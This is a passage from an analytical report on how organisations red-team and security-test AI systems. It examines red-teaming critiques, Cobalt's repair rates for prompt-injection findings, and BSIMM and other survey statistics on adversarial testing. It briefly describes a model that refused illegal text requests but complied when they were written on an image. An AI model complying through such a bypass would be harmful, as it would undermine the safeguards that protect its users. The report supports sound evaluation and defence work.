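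Fiedler found differences of this kind when two judging models graded answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, reusing a single calibration gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler studied correct answers rather than attacks, but the mathematics is the same. The bank should label a new sample after each change of model, or use a check on the tool's records that does not depend on the model's wording.

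### The release decision

Before seeing the results, the bank should decide which ones would stop a release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its questions for organisers of such exercises. The questions cover what level of risk is acceptable, who will carry out the repair, and how the organisation will judge whether it worked.

For the refund assistant, the bank might require that the payment system reject every forbidden request in the direct test, that both control emails give the right result, and that a tester who knows about the repair fail to obtain a forbidden refund within two weeks. The bank might accept that the assistant sometimes still requests a forbidden refund, since the payment system would refuse it, but could not accept this if the model's training were the only protection. The decision record should list the model, prompt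 and tool versions, because the results apply only to that combination.

### How often organisations repair what testers find

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, reports in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* that 32% of its findings in AI and language-model systems in 2026 were high-risk, compared with about 12% of findings normally. Customers had resolved 38.4% of the AI findings, up 17 percentage points from the previous year but still the lowest rate for any type of system. The rate for application programming interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%.

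Prompt injection accounted for 37.6% of the AI findings, and about a third of those cases were severe. Excessive agency was much rarer, at 4%, but slightly more likely to be severe.

The 32% and 12% figures are the shares of findings rated high-risk in AI and conventional applications. They don't measure which kind of application is more dangerous, although Cobalt calls the difference a 2.7-fold increase in risk. For example, an AI application with 10 findings would have about three serious flaws at 32%, while a conventional application with 50 findings would have six at 12%. The systems also belong to organisations that chose to buy tests from Cobalt, and the company benefits if readers conclude that AI needs more testing.

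The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026. Cobalt attributes this to customers fixing only the easy problems in 2025 and then starting on harder ones that require redesign, retraining or work with suppliers. This is plausible and fits the higher resolution rate, but customers may also have become slower at repairing the same kinds of flaw, and the two medians don't show which explanation is right. The medians also exclude findings that remain open, which are the majority if the 38.4% resolution rate applies to high-risk findings too.

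Cobalt also surveyed 450 security leaders and practitioners. Of the leaders, 57% believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Cobalt treats this as evidence that managers underestimate the work involved. If so, it is safer to base a release decision on a repeated test than on a manager's assurance.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer, when companies and regulators present it as an answer to every risk. The six exercises they examined covered models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and included red teaming at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model.

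It was often difficult to tell whether developers had dealt with what the testers found. Developers of publicly available models often withheld details of their repairs, and only half the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become a form of "approval-stamping", in which a company announces that it has held an exercise but does not say what it found or fixed.

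The quality of the exercises also varied. Some lasted for months, but paid members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Some of these participants kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder problems unexplored. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red teaming is only a small part of what organisations need.

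Feffer and colleagues relied on public information, so they could not see private repairs. The exercises they studied mostly concerned harmful output from general-purpose models, and a company can verify a repair to a refund tool more easily than an improvement in a chatbot's behavior. Still, Cobalt's low resolution rate suggests that unrepaired findings are common in business applications too.

The case for red teaming is that it finds problems other methods miss. Feffer and colleagues accept this, noting that each of the six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests appeared to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use red teams to find harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one of their tests, a model usually refused illegal requests in ordinary text but often complied when the testers wrote the request on an image, a weakness that a text-only benchmark would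 have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, which is hard to reconcile with treating one exercise as proof that a system is safe. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to companies that use red teaming as proof of safety than to those that use it to find flaws to fix. Outsiders can ask whether any finding from a particular exercise led to a change in the system and whether someone then attacked the changed version.

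Even a well-run exercise may not affect a release if nobody involved can block the release. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may hesitate to recommend blocking its own company's product, while external testers may recommend a block but be unable to enforce it. They suggest combining the two, provided the company must disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded.

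## How the reported doubling of adversarial testing was measured

The claim that adversarial testing has more than doubled rests on a rise from three firms to six. It comes from the *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a recurring study of participating firms' security activities by Black Duck, which sells application security products and services. In *BSIMM14* (2023), assessors credited 3 of 130 firms with adversarial testing. In the next edition, *BSIMM15*, they credited 6 of 121. The public counts support the arithmetic, but they do not show whether any of the six firms tested an AI model.

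### How a count became a claim about AI

In the highlights of its January 2025 press release for BSIMM15, Black Duck (2025) reported that the number of organisations conducting adversarial tests had doubled, and in a later paragraph that the use of such tests had more than doubled. Both versions are correct. The number of firms rose from three to six, an increase of 100%. The share of firms rose by more, from 2.31% to 4.96%, an increase of 115%, because the pool also shrank by nine firms. The release includes neither the counts nor the shares, so its readers could not tell how few firms were involved.

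In the same release, Black Duck reported a 67% increase in organisations that run software composition analysis, which identifies the components in a program, on their code repositories. This figure is based on even fewer firms. The number listed in the scorecards rose from two to three, which is a 50% increase, and their share rose by 61%. The increase is 67% only if it is calculated after rounding the shares to 1.5% and 2.5%.

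Black Duck also reported a 22% rise in firms that produce a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. That figure is the growth in their share, from 16.9% to 20.7%, while their number rose 14%, from 22 to 25. The release also repeats the earlier edition's totals of 11,100 security professionals and 270,000 developers, although the pool had changed, so Black Duck may have carried them over by mistake. The reported doubling, however, agrees with both scorecards.

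The link to AI came from the text around the number. Black Duck put the doubling in a paragraph about organisations struggling to define and secure the attack surface of AI. The BSIMM15 report was more explicit, stating that clients' uncertainty about the subject "appears to be contributing" to the doubling, according to a passage quoted by ReversingLabs, another security company. A Black Duck article about the report placed the figure under a heading about securing AI and new technologies.

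Trade publications arranged the material the same way. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered adversarial testing and then defences for AI-driven attack surfaces. Information Security Buzz reported the doubling under the heading "AI & Automation".

The strongest version appeared in a trade publication in February 2025. In *Real-World AppSec Priorities Observed in BSIMM15*, Boote (2025) took the rise as a sign that companies increasingly recognised the importance of continuously testing AI models. Boote, a Black Duck consultant who co-wrote BSIMM15, conceded in the next sentence that it was not yet possible to attribute the rise definitively to concerns about AI, so this explanation is a suggestion and should not be cited as a finding.

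### How BSIMM credits a firm

BSIMM began in 2008, when a group of application security specialists interviewed executives at nine firms whose programmes they considered highly effective. They identified 110 activities and recorded which firms carried out each one. By BSIMM14 the list had grown to 126. In the study, Black Duck reports what participating firms do without claiming that every firm should do the same.

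A firm joins by undergoing an assessment. Black Duck markets the assessment as a way for firms to compare themselves with others and plan improvements, and each firm receives a detailed report. An assessment takes roughly a month of a consultant's time and involves more than a dozen interviews. According to *Exploring the Shift*, an academic study of BSIMM data, the interviewees typically include the head of the software security group, some of its members, and people from software development whose work involves security.

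The assessor then decides which activities the firm deserves credit for. Black Duck requires a credited activity to cover enough of the organisation, be formal enough for people to repeat it consistently, and go deep enough to manage the risk. Each credit is called an observation, and the published scorecard shows the total number of observations for each activity.

The scorecard records only whether a firm earns the credit, not how much testing it does. A firm that runs thousands of adversarial tests before every release counts the same as one that barely meets the three conditions. Black Duck's statement that the "use" of adversarial tests more than doubled therefore doesn't show that firms ran twice as many tests, though it could easily be read that way. In principle, the six firms in BSIMM15 could have run fewer tests in total than the three in BSIMM14.

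A firm's results stay in the pool until the firm is reassessed or the results become too old. For BSIMM14, Black Duck added 23 firms and removed 23 others whose results were out of date. It had assessed only 32 firms in the previous 12 months, so most of the 130 sets of results were more than a year old. BSIMM is therefore slow to reflect changes at a firm. If a bank was assessed in 2022 and began adversarial testing of its chatbot in 2024, BSIMM15 would still use the bank's 2022 results unless the bank had been reassessed.

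### What activity ST3.5 covers

The model lists adversarial testing as ST3.5, "Begin to build and apply adversarial security tests (abuse cases)". BSIMM14, published by Black Duck, describes this as work for quality assurance (QA) teams, who check software before its release. They add tests based on abuse cases, moving from checking that features work to trying to break the software. BSIMM14 suggests re-creating the organisation's past incidents. Teams can also draw on security policies, standards, intelligence about attacks, or a list of the attacks that matter most to the organisation.

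The description does not mention AI or machine learning. The activity is also much older than the current interest in language models. It was already in BSIMM before the fifth edition, when the authors moved it to the third and rarest level. BSIMM14 does mention AI elsewhere, for instance in a comment that AI tools can help people review code but probably lack the context to replace them, so the authors evidently included AI where they thought it relevant.

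A firm can therefore earn this credit without owning any AI models. Suppose an intruder once sent a false software update to a company's heart monitor. If the company's QA team now replays that attack and others like it before each release, consistently across its products, the company meets the definition.

Conversely, the bank in earlier sections could attack its customer assistant every month and get no credit under ST3.5. If it hired an outside company, the assessor would probably record the work as external penetration testing, which BSIMM counts separately. BSIMM's entry for in-depth external tests gives red team exercises as an example. Black Duck had already credited 104 of the 121 firms in BSIMM15 with using external penetration testers. If all 104 had added AI models to those tests, that count would still have been 104. A trial on one chatbot might also cover too little of the organisation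 to earn any credit.

The Black Duck article on BSIMM15 lists five existing activities that can help organisations address AI security, including gathering intelligence about attacks and making code review mandatory, but adversarial testing is not among them. BSIMM15 also introduced the activity of creating standards for the adoption of new technologies, intended for firms adopting innovations such as AI, but the scorecard shows no firms doing this. According to the article, most participants had yet to define the attack surface that AI creates. A few firms may still have been testing their AI models, but this makes a general move towards adversarial testing seem unlikely.

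### Three firms, then six, then perhaps nine

A later edition, BSIMM16, appeared in February 2026. An unofficial spreadsheet of its results lists 9 of 111 firms as doing ST3.5. The table includes that count and shows how wide the uncertainty would be if each pool were a random sample of a larger group of firms.

| Edition | Firms credited with ST3.5 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
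| BSIMM14 (2023) | 3 of 130 | 2.3% | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| BSIMM15 (January 2025) | 6 of 121 | 5.0% | 1.8% to 10.5% |
| BSIMM16 (February 2026), unofficial count | 9 of 111 | 8.1% | 3.8% to 14.8% |

The unofficial count needs checking against the scorecard in the BSIMM16 report. Several other counts in the spreadsheet yield the percentages that Black Duck (2026) published in the official release, which gives the count some indirect support. For example, the spreadsheet implies the same 29% rise as the release in the share of firms that offer security expertise through open collaboration channels. However, it implies a 32% rise in firms that write custom rules for code review tools, while the release gives 10%. At least one of the spreadsheet's counts may therefore be wrong, or Black Duck may have calculated that percentage differently.

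The intervals for BSIMM14 and BSIMM15 overlap for most of their length. If the nine credits from those two editions were distributed at random among all 251 entries, BSIMM15 would receive six or more about one time in five. The same calculation for BSIMM14 and BSIMM16 gives a chance of about 4%. If the BSIMM16 count of nine is right, the rise over two editions is harder to attribute to chance than the doubling that Black Duck announced.

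These calculations are only illustrative. Firms choose to take part in BSIMM, so the pools are not random samples. Many firms also appear in both editions, so the pools are not independent. A proper comparison would follow those firms and count how many started or stopped adversarial testing. Even the most favourable result, in which three existing participants started and none stopped, would be weak evidence of a wider trend, because if starting and stopping were equally likely, three changes would all be starts one time in eight.

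Black Duck credited three participating firms with adversarial testing, and then six. Those counts need intervals only when someone uses them to describe organisations in general, rather than just the participants.

Small counts also magnify errors of judgement. If one assessor had been slightly more generous to one firm in BSIMM14 and another slightly stricter with one firm in BSIMM15, the counts would have been four and five, and Black Duck would have reported a 25% increase instead of a doubling.

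The previous change in ST3.5 shows how easily this happens. In one passage of BSIMM14, Black Duck reported that adversarial testing had declined by 25%. A 25% decline to three firms is a drop from four, so the count fell by one firm. Another passage in the same report assigns the 25% decline to a different activity, writing abuse cases, but the count for that activity was 16 in BSIMM14, and no whole number of firms falls to 16 with a drop that rounds to 25%. The likely sequence over four editions is therefore four, three, six and nine, and part of the doubling was a recovery from an unusually low year.

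Black Duck attributed the loss of that one firm to tighter budgets and a move away from expensive manual work. A year later, it attributed the gain of three firms to uncertainty about AI. Either explanation might be correct for the firms concerned, but the counts are too small to test either one.

### Firms that join and leave

Black Duck publishes anonymised totals, so outsiders cannot tell from the scorecard whether any firm changed what it did. Three existing participants may have started adversarial testing between the two editions, as most readers would assume. Three firms that had done such tests for years may instead have joined the study. Or one of the original three may have left while four others joined the study or started testing.

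There is some evidence that new participants affect the count for this activity. The BSIMM14 figures by industry imply that all three credited firms were among the 39 in the technology group. None was among the 43 financial firms. Black Duck also published results for the 49 participants that had been assessed at least twice, and none had earned credit for ST3.5 in its first or second assessment. The three credited firms were therefore probably on their first assessment. If a few more technology companies that already did this testing joined for BSIMM15, the count would rise without any company changing its testing.

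BSIMM has assessed many of its participants only once, so it has no earlier results to show whether their programmes changed. *Exploring the Shift* reports that 141 organisations had been through one assessment by April 2020, while 70 had been through two or more.

The pool shrank from 130 firms to 121 and then to 111, which can increase the share of firms carrying out an activity even if their number stays the same. If the same number of firms carried out an activity in all three editions, their share would rise by 7% and then by another 9%. A larger share accurately describes the firms that remain, but it does not mean that any of them adopted the activity.

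The firms that leave may also differ from those that stay. Black Duck notes that firms that keep returning for assessments tend to score higher. If firms with weaker programmes are more likely to let their results expire, the average score in the pool will rise as they drop out.

### A 10% rise from one more firm

BSIMM16 contains a clearer example of the same effect. In its release, Black Duck described AI as the main force reshaping security priorities, and first cited a 10% rise in teams that use attack intelligence to track emerging AI vulnerabilities. In BSIMM15, 77 of 121 firms gathered and used attack intelligence. In BSIMM16, according to the unofficial spreadsheet, 78 of 111 did. The share rose from 63.6% to 70.3%, a relative increase of 10%, but the number of firms doing this rose by one.

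Nearly all of that increase occurred because the pool of firms shrank. If the count had stayed at 77, the share would still have risen by 9%. Over the longer record, the count fell. Black Duck credited 81 firms with the same activity in BSIMM14, in 2023, and 78 in BSIMM16.

The same release says traditional security awareness training is beginning to rebound after years of decline. The number of firms credited with it fell from 62 in BSIMM15 to 61 in the spreadsheet, but the share rose from 51.2% to 55.0% because the pool had lost ten firms.

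The reference to AI vulnerabilities also goes beyond the activity's title, "Gather and use attack intelligence". A firm can earn credit for the activity by following reports of attacks on web servers. Black Duck similarly linked two other activities to AI. It described ranking applications by risk as a way to decide where code from language models is safe to use, and custom rules for code review tools as a way to catch flaws in AI-generated code. Firms may well use both for these purposes now, but BSIMM14's descriptions of them do not mention AI-generated code.

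The official release does not mention adversarial tests. This is surprising if the unofficial count is correct, because a rise from six firms to nine would be a 64% increase in the share of firms, far larger than the 10% rise that Black Duck led with. The release's findings about AI mostly concern AI-written code. A later article by Black Duck has the same emphasis, and describes firms extending their reviews and policies to cover AI-assisted development, which is useful but different from attacking a model.

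### What related activities show

If firms were increasingly attacking their own systems because of AI, other activities that involve thinking or acting like an attacker would probably become more common too. The table compares five activities across the three editions.

| Activity | BSIMM14 (130 firms) | BSIMM15 (121 firms) | BSIMM16 (111 firms, unofficial) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Write attack patterns and abuse cases | 16 | 18 | 20 |
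| Run adversarial tests in QA (ST3.5) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Have a group that researches new attacks | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Use automation that mimics attackers | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Write attack patterns for particular technologies | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The first three rows show that steadily more firms write abuse cases, more test with them, and more have people who develop new attacks. These increases are small, but the pool of firms shrank over the same period, so a smaller denominator cannot explain them. They are the best evidence in BSIMM that firms are becoming more interested in attacking their own software.

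The counts in the last two rows fell, and both activities are relevant to AI. Testing a language model thoroughly usually requires automated attacks. If many participants had begun serious testing of such models, one might expect more of them to use automation that mimics attackers, but the number doing so fell from eight to five. The number of firms writing attack patterns for particular technologies, one of the five activities that Black Duck recommends for AI security, fell from 13 to nine. These counts are as small as those for ST3.5, so the declines deserve the same caution as the doubling.

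The growth in attack research groups also started too early to be mainly a response to the events of 2024. Black Duck recorded the largest jump in BSIMM14, when the count rose by 11 firms. At the time, it associated the increase with companies whose products are used in places they do not control, and who therefore need to understand unusual attacks.

The table also shows that ST3.5 remains rare. In BSIMM15, three times as many firms wrote attack patterns and abuse cases as ran tests based on them. Some of the other 12 firms may use their abuse cases in design reviews or give them to penetration testers, which BSIMM records under other activities. The rest may never test theirs.

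### Who takes part, and who publishes the results

The participants are atypical. Black Duck says they include some of the most advanced companies in the world, and it names Bank of America, Lenovo and Johnson & Johnson among them. BSIMM14's participants averaged about 2,000 developers each. An assessment is also worthwhile only for firms that have an established security programme or seriously intend to build one. If only 5% of these firms run adversarial tests in QA, the share among ordinary companies is probably lower, although BSIMM has no data on them.

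Black Duck also has a commercial interest in the results. It promotes BSIMM assessments, and its customers are more likely to spend money on security if they believe their peers are doing so. This does not make the counts false, but it helps explain why Black Duck would lead a press release with large relative increases and leave out the small numbers behind them. In its favour, Black Duck publishes full scorecards, so anyone can check its claims, and it reports activities that have become less common as well as those that have grown.

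BSIMM's method is stronger than that of most industry surveys. A questionnaire usually relies on one person's answer, and that person may not know what happens elsewhere in the company or may interpret "adversarial testing" broadly. In the Cobalt survey described earlier, for example, security leaders were far more likely than practitioners to believe that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines. A BSIMM assessor can ask both groups about the same activity. Black Duck says that assessors conduct interviews and gather evidence, and they apply a written definition that stays fairly stable between editions.

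The six firms in BSIMM15 therefore probably did test their software against abuse cases regularly. Some companies that claim to run such tests in a questionnaire would probably fail an assessment. But a questionnaire can include a direct question about whether a company attacks its AI models, while assessors don't have to find this out under the definition of ST3.5.

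## What other surveys of AI security testing measure

Several recent surveys have asked directly about the security of AI systems, with results ranging from 6% to 85%. Most of that range comes from differences in who answered, what counted as a test, and which organisations each percentage covers.

### HackerOne's 66%

The highest figure for testing itself comes from HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming and other security tests. It surveyed security leaders in January and February 2026 and reported that 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* gives the sample as 303 leaders and shortens the finding to "66% formally test most systems".

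HackerOne surveyed only people who oversee or contribute to tracking, managing or testing their organisation's AI systems, at organisations in six countries with revenue of at least $250 million. This excluded companies where nobody does any of this work, which are the least likely to test. The 66% therefore describes large companies that already have someone looking after their AI, and is not an estimate of the share of all organisations that test. The sample size is a much smaller problem. If HackerOne had drawn its 303 leaders at random from such companies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

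HackerOne's figure also doesn't show how many AI systems go untested. If every company in the 66% tested exactly 61% of its systems and the others tested none, the average company would test 40% of its systems. If the 66% tested everything and the others tested 60%, the average would be 86%.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as a test. *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, an article by Stephens for HackerOne, lists the seven "testing methods" the survey offered. Five look for weaknesses: AI red teaming, automated adversarial tools, scans for known flaws, external tests, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The other two, monitoring and guardrails, watch or restrict a system while it runs. Stephens notes that guardrails don't replace testing, but a respondent whose company monitors its chatbot could reasonably have called that chatbot tested.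 In the same survey, 54% of leaders planned to start using external AI-focused tests within 12 months, so probably no more than 46% were already using them.

HackerOne's headline result is a 28-point "AI Security Gap". It calculated this by subtracting the 66% from the 94% of respondents who were running more AI systems than a year earlier. The difference has no clear meaning, because a company that added one AI system and tests all its AI systems belongs to both groups. On its report page, HackerOne defines the gap differently, as companies that test 60% or less of their AI, which would be about 34% of the sample. In the headline of its press release, HackerOne calls these "organizations that lack testing", although a company that tests half its AI systems would be one of them.

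### What SANS and HiddenLayer asked

The SANS Institute trains security professionals, and its courses include one on penetration testing of AI systems. Its *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT professionals, all from organisations that were using AI or planning to. The share using AI in red team work rose from 33% to 61% in a year. This figure counts the use of AI as a tool for attacking any kind of target, so it doesn't show how many respondents test AI models themselves.

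The figure closest to AI testing is much lower. When asked about their work on governing AI, 30% of respondents reported AI security assessments and penetration testing, more than reported any other activity. The percentages for the four activities Bromiley lists add up to 91%, which suggests that respondents could choose only one. If so, some who chose another activity may also run tests. It is also unclear whether all respondents answered the question. If only the 76% of security teams with a governance role did, the figure would be about 23% of all respondents. An "assessment" also may not involve an attack.

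Bromiley shares some of that doubt when it comes to suppliers. The share of organisations running AI-specific assessments of third parties rose from 57% to 69%, but so did the share trusting vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, from 27% to 47%. If both 2026 figures have the same base, at least 16% of organisations do both. Bromiley concludes that an organisation can do both only if its assessment is a form-filling exercise.

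The SANS survey also suggests that executives report more security work than the people who do it. A separate group of 57 senior leaders answered an identically worded question about whether their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme. Half said yes, compared with 36% of practitioners. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same organisations, and with so few leaders the difference is only just larger than chance would readily produce, but it is in the same direction as Cobalt's finding about repair deadlines. Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors (SANS Institute, 2026).

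HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders for a report released in March (HiddenLayer, 2026). The findings it announced cover breaches, budgets and employees' unapproved use of AI, but not the share of companies that do adversarial testing. On its report page, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the company describes such testing as "uneven" without giving a number, and refers to research from more than 500 security professionals rather than 250. According to Business Journal Daily, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. People who don't know that may not know what their colleagues have tested either, so their answers to questionnaires about testing may be unreliable.

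HiddenLayer's first report, published when companies were setting budgets for 2024, included a figure for testing. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* reports that 14% of IT leaders said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on AI models. That 14% and HackerOne's 66% do not establish a nearly fivefold increase in two years, because the two companies asked different questions of different kinds of people. Repeating HiddenLayer's question would be far more informative, even though it combines planning with testing.

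Academic studies from before the spread of chatbots provide useful history, but the two described here don't give a baseline percentage for today's surveys. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Such a small set of interviews can show why companies struggle, but not how common testing was. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, focusing on the attacks they had encountered and how much attacks worried them.

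### The World Economic Forum's rise from 37% to 64%

The strongest sign of growth comes from a question that the World Economic Forum, an international organisation for business and political leaders, has asked twice. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations that said they had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The Forum describes this relative increase of 73% as nearly doubling.

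The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) used answers from 321 people surveyed in September and October 2024. The following year's edition used answers from 804 people in 92 countries, surveyed the autumn before it came out. They included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, along with academics, public-sector leaders and members of civil society. The Forum describes their jobs and countries, but not how it found them.

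The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 21 to 33 points. A change in who answered could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Suppose that, in either year, 80% of people from well-organised companies would say yes, and 20% of everyone else. For the result to move from 37% to 64% without any company changing, the share of respondents from well-organised companies would have to grow from 28% to 73%. So some organisations in the Forum's network probably introduced a process during that year.

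However, the process does not have to involve an attack. A bank can truthfully answer yes whether it sends every AI supplier a questionnaire and files the reply or spends a month trying to make the tool leak data. "AI tools" also suggests products that an organisation buys, so a respondent might not think of a fraud detector that the bank trained itself.

In the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum's 64% is made up of 40% of organisations that review their AI tools periodically before deploying them and 24% that assess them only once. If the 2026 questionnaire offered two ways to say yes and the earlier one offered only one, that alone might have produced a few more positive answers.

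### An official survey as a check

Governments have less reason than vendors to overstate or understate the amount of testing, and they can afford better samples. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), used a random sample of 2,112 businesses, weighted to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The research company Ipsos carried out the survey between August and December 2025.

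Only 21% of UK businesses had adopted any AI tools, although the share was 45% among those with at least 250 employees. Another 10% were adopting AI or actively considering it. Of these two groups combined, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. That is about 7% of all UK businesses. Even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would make up only 35% of adopters.

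This is far below the Forum's 64%, but the two results are compatible. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, whereas the Forum surveyed security chiefs, chief executives and other specialists. DSIT's group also included businesses that were still thinking about AI, which had little reason to have a process yet. Another 38% of the group planned to introduce one within a year.

DSIT's published findings on AI include no figure for testing, so readers can use them to check claims about policies but not claims about attacks on models. The AI questions were new in this edition, so the answers show no trend, but they provide a baseline if DSIT repeats the questions.

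DSIT had previously commissioned another company, IFF Research, to study AI and cyber security in UK businesses. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 90% of businesses had at least one general arrangement for governance or risk management. Among those that had no AI-specific practices and did not plan to adopt any, 14% had not considered such practices or did not know enough about them. Another 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. That can be a good reason, since a company that uses AI only to draft advertisements has much less to test than a bank with an AI agent that issues refunds.

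A commercial survey in the same country produced a very different result. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* reports that 85% of organisations polled by Databarracks, a business continuity company, assess AI risk at least once a year. This figure has the weakest connection to testing of any here, because "AI risk" could cover criminals' use of AI as well as flaws in a company's own models, and an annual discussion in a risk committee would count as an assessment.

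### From having a policy to testing every change

Two smaller surveys asked whether organisations had carried out any test or assessment. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) describes a survey by the technology company SandboxAQ of more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the European Union. The survey found that 28% of organisations had conducted a full AI-specific security assessment.

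Kiteworks, a data security company, conducted the other survey, questioning 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that 6% of education organisations had conducted AI red teaming. The survey averaged 22 or 23 respondents per industry, so that 6% is probably one or two people. The article's subtitle gives the figure as 6% of "student-facing systems", but the survey counted organisations, which may each run a different number of systems.

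The table puts the main results together, with the survey's funder in the last column.

| Source | Who answered | Fieldwork or publication | What the figure covers | Result | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| HackerOne | 303 security leaders involved with their company's AI | January–February 2026 | Formally test at least 61% of AI systems | 66% | HackerOne |
| Bromiley | 536 professionals at organisations using or planning AI | Published July 2026 | Report AI security assessments and penetration testing as governance work | 30% | 14 sponsors |
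| BetaNews, on SandboxAQ | More than 100 senior security leaders | Published July 2025 | Have conducted a full AI-specific assessment | 28% | SandboxAQ |
| BetaNews, on HiddenLayer | IT leaders | About 2024 | Plan and test for adversarial attacks on models | 14% | HiddenLayer |
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | Published March 2026 | Breaches, budgets and unapproved AI | No testing figure announced | HiddenLayer |
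| THE Journal, on Kiteworks | Education organisations among 225 respondents | Published January 2026 | Have conducted AI red teaming | 6% | Kiteworks |
| World Economic Forum | 321 executives and specialists | September–October 2024 | Have a process to assess AI tools before deployment | 37% | World Economic Forum |
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives and specialists | August–October 2025 | The same process | 64% | World Economic Forum |
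| DSIT | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | August–December 2025 | Have practices to manage AI's cyber risks | 24% | UK government |

The results do not follow the order one would expect, in which having a policy is most common, having run one test is less common, and testing most systems is least common. The share of organisations that test most of their systems (66%) is more than twice the share that have conducted one full assessment (28%). Part of the difference may be real growth between 2025 and 2026, and a "full" assessment is a demanding standard, but HackerOne's screening of respondents and its broad list of methods probably explain much of it.

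The same bank could give very different answers about AI security testing depending on how a survey words the question. Suppose the bank has ten AI systems and a policy that requires a security review before it buys any AI tool. Last year it hired testers to attack its customer assistant. The supplier has since replaced the model, and nobody has tested the assistant again.

This bank would say yes to the Forum's question, because it has a process, and probably yes if asked whether it had ever conducted AI red teaming. It would fall outside HackerOne's 66%, because it has tested one system in ten, and it would say no if asked whether it tests after every change. None of the surveys in the table measures that last practice. The Forum's 40% for periodic reviews comes closest, but a yearly review could miss several changes.

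### How 8% and 66% can both be accurate

The unofficial BSIMM16 count for adversarial testing, about 8% of firms, looks incompatible with HackerOne's 66%. An invented group of 200 large companies shows how both could be correct:

- In 90 of the companies, someone tracks, manages or tests AI systems. Of these 90, 59 formally test most of their AI, which is 66%.
- In 16 of the 200, quality assurance teams run tests based on abuse cases, consistently enough to satisfy a BSIMM assessor. That is 8%.
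- Six of those 16 include an AI model in the tests. The other ten test only ordinary software.

If the 110 companies with nobody responsible for AI don't test it, then 59 of the 200 companies, or about 30%, test most of their AI. Neither HackerOne's method nor BSIMM's would produce this figure. HackerOne's would leave out the 110 companies, while BSIMM's would leave out many of the 59 and count ten companies that had never attacked a model.

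HackerOne also relied on one leader's answer, which no assessor checked. If some of the 59 would fail an assessor's inspection, the true figure would be lower than 30%. The example cannot show the real share, but it shows that it would be a mistake to average the two percentages or treat one as a correction of the other.

### A question and a sample that would measure growth

A survey of growth needs a question that separates attacks on AI from other security work. It could ask:

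> In the past 12 months, has anyone, with your organisation's permission, attacked one of its AI systems to see whether they could make it do something you forbid?

Respondents could answer "yes", "no", "don't know" or "we have no AI systems". A short note would define AI systems to include fraud detectors and other predictive models as well as chatbots and agents. It would exclude supplier questionnaires, monitoring, checks of AI-written code and the use of AI to attack other software. Tests that looked only for offensive output would not count, nor would a supplier's tests of its model.

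In DSIT's survey, 18% of businesses could not say whether they held any of three well-known security certifications, even though the respondent was the person most responsible for cyber security. Without a "don't know" option, these respondents would have had to answer yes or no, which would have made the results less accurate.

Organisations that say yes would then report how many AI systems they use, how many of those had an adversarial test in the past 12 months, and whether they repeated the test before release when they last changed the model, instructions or tools of their most exposed system. The answers would distinguish companies that have run one test from those that test most of their systems, and identify those that retest after changes.

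The survey should sample companies at random from a national business register, as DSIT's does, and should include companies with no AI. It would need to include more large companies than a simple random sample would, and then weight the results to restore the correct proportions. DSIT interviewed only 155 large businesses, of which perhaps 70 had adopted AI. If 20% of those 70 tested their AI, the margin of error would be about nine points either way, which is too wide to detect most changes from one year to the next.

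The number of interviews the survey needs depends on the size of the change it has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, it would need about 435 organisations in each year. A rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100, because the same five points are harder to tell from chance when the starting share is larger. Weighting would increase both numbers somewhat. If the percentages refer only to large companies that use AI, and 45% of large companies do, interviewers would have to reach about 970 large companies to find 435 that use it.

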